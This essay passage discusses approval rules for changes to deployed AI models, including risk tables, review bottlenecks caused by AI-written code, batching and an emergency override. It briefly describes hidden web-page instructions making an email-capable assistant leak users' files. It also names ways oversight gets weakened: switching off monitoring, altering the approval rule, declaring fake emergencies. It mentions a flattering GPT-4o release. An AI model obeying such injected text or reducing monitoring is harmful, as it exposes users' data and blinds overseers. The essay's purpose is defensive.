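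Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives a million answers an hour. A bad prompt edit spoils 5% of them, and staff notice after two hours and restore the old prompt in ten minutes. Users get about 108,000 bad answers. A bad fine-tune merge spoils only 0.1%, but nobody notices for 30 days and reversing it takes another day. Users get 744,000 bad answers, nearly seven times as many. The formula counts all bad answers equally, so a company should give more weight to dangerous answers than to clumsy ones.

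### Ten changes

The ratings below are judgements based on the five tests, not an industry standard. All ten changes would also go through any automatic tests that apply. The company should log all ten, and may be legally required to.

| Change | Users reached | Harm noticed within | Time to undo | Can a reviewer understand it? | How often | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling fix in a prompt | All | Hours | Minutes | Yes | Very often | One person |
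| New instruction on a political topic | All | Hours to months | Minutes | Mostly | Sometimes | Two people |
| Loosened refusal rule | All | Weeks, or never | Minutes | Wording only | Sometimes | Two people plus independent tests |
| New tool permission | Users of the tool | Hours to weeks | Minutes, but its actions may be permanent | Partly | Sometimes | Two people plus independent tests |
| Looser safety filter threshold | All | Weeks, or never | Minutes | Not from the number alone | Sometimes | Two people plus independent tests |
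| Fine-tune merge | All | Days to months | Up to a day | No | Sometimes | Two people plus independent tests |
| Swap to a tested checkpoint | All | Days to months | Up to a day | Through its digest and test report | Sometimes | Two people |
| Return to an approved version | All | Hours | Up to a day | Yes, from the earlier review | Rarely | One person |
| Switching off monitoring | All, indirectly | Perhaps never | Minutes, but lost records stay lost | Yes | Rarely | Two people |
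| Altering the approval rule | All, indirectly | Perhaps never | Minutes, but not for changes it let through | Yes | Rarely | Two people plus independent tests |

A one-letter edit can reverse an instruction, for example by changing "now" to "not", so the maker shouldn't decide what counts as a spelling fix. Software could allow a one-person edit only if it replaces a string that isn't in the dictionary with a similar word that is. A dishonest maker might still change the typo "nto" to "into" when the sentence needed "not", so a checker should review a random sample of these edits afterwards.

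For a political instruction, the checker mainly needs to read the wording and compare it with the company's published policy. As Grok's prompt edits showed, the checker can't tell from the wording how far the model's answers will move. An automatic test can measure much of this by putting the same political and unrelated questions to the old and new versions. There is a good case for adding independent tests shortly before an election, when a slight slant could do damage before anyone measured it.

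A refusal rule is just as easy to read but needs stricter treatment, because a user who wanted dangerous instructions has no reason to complain about getting them. Wording such as "Answer detailed chemistry questions from students" can also mislead, because it sounds reasonable but the model can't verify who is a student. Testers should pretend to be students and try to get material the company still wants to withhold.

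A new tool permission can cause harm outside the conversation. If a company lets its assistant send email, hidden instructions on a web page might cause it to send a user's private files to a stranger, and restoring the old settings won't undo the leak. Access to a calculator is much less risky, so two people could approve it without independent tests.

The effect of changing a filter's threshold depends on how many messages score near it. Suppose a filter blocks messages with a risk score of 0.80 or more, and an engineer wants to raise the threshold to 0.90. If the service gets 10 million messages a day and 0.2% score between the two values, the filter will let through 20,000 more messages a day. Testers need to read a sample of those messages to check whether they are harmless. Tightening the filter is less dangerous because users complain when it wrongly blocks their messages, so two people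 would be enough.

The checkpoint swap has a lower requirement than the merge because the independent tests have already taken place. If they haven't, the swap needs the same treatment as a merge. Even a tested checkpoint should need a second signature, which takes little effort and can stop a release meant only for an internal trial from going to the public. The server will reject a file with the wrong digest, but that check doesn't show which use the company intended.

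Switching off monitoring does no harm by itself, but it hides whatever happens next, so it should be treated more strictly than a spelling fix that every user receives. A NIST control requires two people to move or delete the audit records an organisation selects. In an example classification by Barrett and colleagues, the power to bypass normal controls, such as by reducing logging, counts as high risk even for public data. For planned maintenance, two people could approve a one-hour gap after which monitoring comes back on automatically.

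Anyone who can alter the approval rule can make all the other changes, so changing the rule should have the strictest requirement in the table. For the independent test, a tester submits a harmless change with one approval missing and confirms that the server refuses it.

### The case against a wide rule

Requiring two people for every change would avoid these arguments, but it would slow down harmless work. Barrett and colleagues warn that extra approvals can hurt productivity, especially when people have to wait for them. The delay can also harm users, because a faulty instruction stays live while its correction waits for approval.

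A rule that covers trivial changes can also weaken responsibility, because two people who sign hundreds of them a week may each leave the checking to the other, like the guards in Sagan's argument. The NIST control on changes makes both people accountable, but this has little effect unless the record shows what each of them checked.

The number of changes is also growing, because AI systems now write much of the code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that counting lines almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

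These figures come from Anthropic, and they reflect well on a tool it sells. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, also described code review as the new constraint (Fortune, 2026), but he works for Anthropic, so this isn't independent confirmation.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence about review. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at an unnamed software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI.

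| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Still, when the load per reviewer doubled, almost all the extra human reviews were silent approvals, which require the least visible work.

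The share of the company's pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality. This supports letting some changes through without a human checker, but reversals are a crude measure and can miss faults that nobody has noticed yet. The company supplied the data and decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, but took no part in the analysis. Outsiders can't check the data, and one company that enthusiastically adopted AI may not be typical.

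Public projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined code from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no detectable AI involvement, but reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of their early 2024 level by June 2026, and to 36% for pull requests with signs of AI use. Counting only whether a review took place would have missed this decline. The decline suggests that reviewers paid less attention, though part of it could reflect longer code that needs fewer comments per line.

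Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests in their GitHub data had no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people used AI to contribute to projects they didn't own, their changes got approval faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

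But reviewers don't always approve AI-written code without examining it closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to merge once that review began. Reviewers may examine some AI-written code closely and have less time for the rest.

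All these studies counted code changes, not prompt edits or fine-tune merges. The same pressure could affect model changes, since an engineer can have an AI system draft 20 versions of a prompt in a few minutes.

### A week of reviews

In this invented example, a company with several AI products makes 363 changes in a week. It has five checkers, who can each spend 25 hours on reviews, or 125 hours in total. A broad rule sends them every change, while a narrow rule sends them every larger change and only a 5% sample of the small ones.

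| Changes | Number | Time for each | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spelling fixes and similar small edits | 300 | 10 minutes | 50 hours | 2.5 hours |
| New prompt instructions | 40 | 30 minutes | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Refusal rules, tool permissions and filter thresholds | 12 | 3 hours | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| Fine-tune merges | 3 | 20 hours | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| Checkpoint swaps, monitoring and approval rules | 8 | 30 minutes | 4 hours | 4 hours |
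| **Total** | **363** | | **170 hours** | **122.5 hours** |

The broad rule requires 45 more hours of checking than the checkers have. If they clear the new instructions and small edits, such as spelling fixes, first, as busy people often do with quick tasks, they will have 55 hours left for 100 hours of more dangerous work, and each merge will get about half the time it needs.

The narrow rule fits, with 2.5 hours to spare. Amazon reportedly used a similar threshold after outages on its shopping site in March 2026. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems.

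Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The company said only one of the incidents involved such tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI agent took from an outdated internal page. The denial doesn't necessarily conflict with a rule that covers critical systems regardless of how engineers write the code.

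Batching can save more time. Suppose the checkers spend two of the three hours for each refusal rule, tool permission or filter threshold running a set of tests and reading the results. If they test the 12 changes in two batches of six, the individual reviews take 12 hours and the tests take 4, for a total of 16 hours instead of 36. This reduces the narrow rule's total to 102.5 hours.

Testing a batch can also reveal faults that appear only when changes interact, as may have happened in the flattering version of GPT-4o. But if a batch fails, the checkers have to find the cause. If a single change caused the failure, they can find it by repeatedly testing half of the changes still in question, which takes at most three more runs for a batch of six. An interaction between two changes may take longer to find. Urgent corrections also can't wait for the next batch.

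Automatic tests can do some but not all of the remaining work. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed code change before it merges. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It did not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the difficulties caused by the volume of code AI produces.

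Thresholds and batching also stop being enough if the volume of changes keeps growing. If the company's changes multiplied by 3.1 and its checkers' hours by 1.5, as pull requests and reviewers did in He and colleagues' study, the narrow rule with batching would need about 318 hours a week, and the checkers would have 187.5. Larger batches would help a little, but they make it harder to find which change caused a test to fail.

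At that point the company has to train more checkers or make fewer dangerous changes. It could cap the number of merges at what its checkers can properly review and make the rest wait. Competitors may not wait, so managers will be tempted to raise the cap or shorten the reviews. He and his colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may skip human review. A manager who wanted less review would then at least have to change a written target.

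None of this shows that a checker understood what he approved. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work. The proposal covers the people who direct and accept the work, but auditors could question a checker in the same way. This would take more expert time, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with such audits.

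### An emergency override

A two-person rule can prolong an emergency if the second person is asleep or offline. An American security requirement reproduced by STIG Viewer (2013) says not to use dual authorisation when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. One version of NIST's control, reproduced by Tenable, says the same. The version in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* only asks organisations to consider the risk.

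A complete exemption would be dangerous for an AI model, because someone who wanted to avoid review could declare an emergency or cause one. A safer override would let one person reverse a change but not introduce behaviour that nobody has approved. Similarly, in the missile force, one launch centre can try to stop a launch but can't launch immediately by itself.

Under this override, the engineer on duty could do any of the following alone:

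- restore a recent release that two people approved and nobody has withdrawn
- switch off a tool, a feature or the whole service
- apply a stricter filter setting that two people approved in advance.

She could not write a new prompt, load other weights, loosen a filter, switch off monitoring or change the list of approved releases. She could still switch off the whole service by herself, because everyone would notice at once and the company could turn it back on.

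The software should require an incident number and immediately alert the maker, the checker and the security team. Barrett and colleagues recommend linking emergency access to a record such as a ticket, so that software can check whether the stated reason is real. A second person should then confirm the new state within, say, 12 hours. If nobody does, the software should alert more senior staff, not automatically restore the release that caused the trouble.

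Someone also has to review each use of the override carefully afterwards, or it can become an everyday shortcut. At Google, according to Barrett and colleagues, the engineer's own team usually does this, because teammates can tell when someone keeps using emergency access unnecessarily. If a team often needs the override for the same task, it probably needs a safer ordinary way to do it.

To see how this would work in an outage, suppose a shop's AI assistant handles 200,000 requests an hour, and 40% of them use a tool that looks up delivery dates. At 14:10 on a Sunday, the assistant starts giving wrong dates. The engineer on duty suspects Friday's release and restores the previous one at 14:25, but the dates are still wrong because a warehouse has changed its date format. Both releases read 10/11 as 10 November instead of 11 October.

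At 14:40 she uses the override again, this time to switch off the lookup tool. Customers now see a message that delivery dates are temporarily unavailable. About 40,000 have already received a wrong date, but no more will.

She could fix the problem by adding one line to the system prompt, but the override doesn't allow it because the line would introduce new behaviour. She phones the second engineer on the rota, who checks the line against 50 recent orders and approves it. The corrected assistant goes live at 15:20. Waiting for him has left about 53,000 requests without a delivery date, but the rule would also have prevented an intruder with her stolen login from causing the outage and then using the outage as an excuse to load his own instructions.

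If the second engineer hadn't answered, the tool would have stayed off. A shop can tolerate that for an afternoon, but a hospital that relies on an assistant to find patients' records might not be able to. The hospital would need to keep two qualified people on call at all times, or have two people approve in advance a reduced service that one person could switch on.
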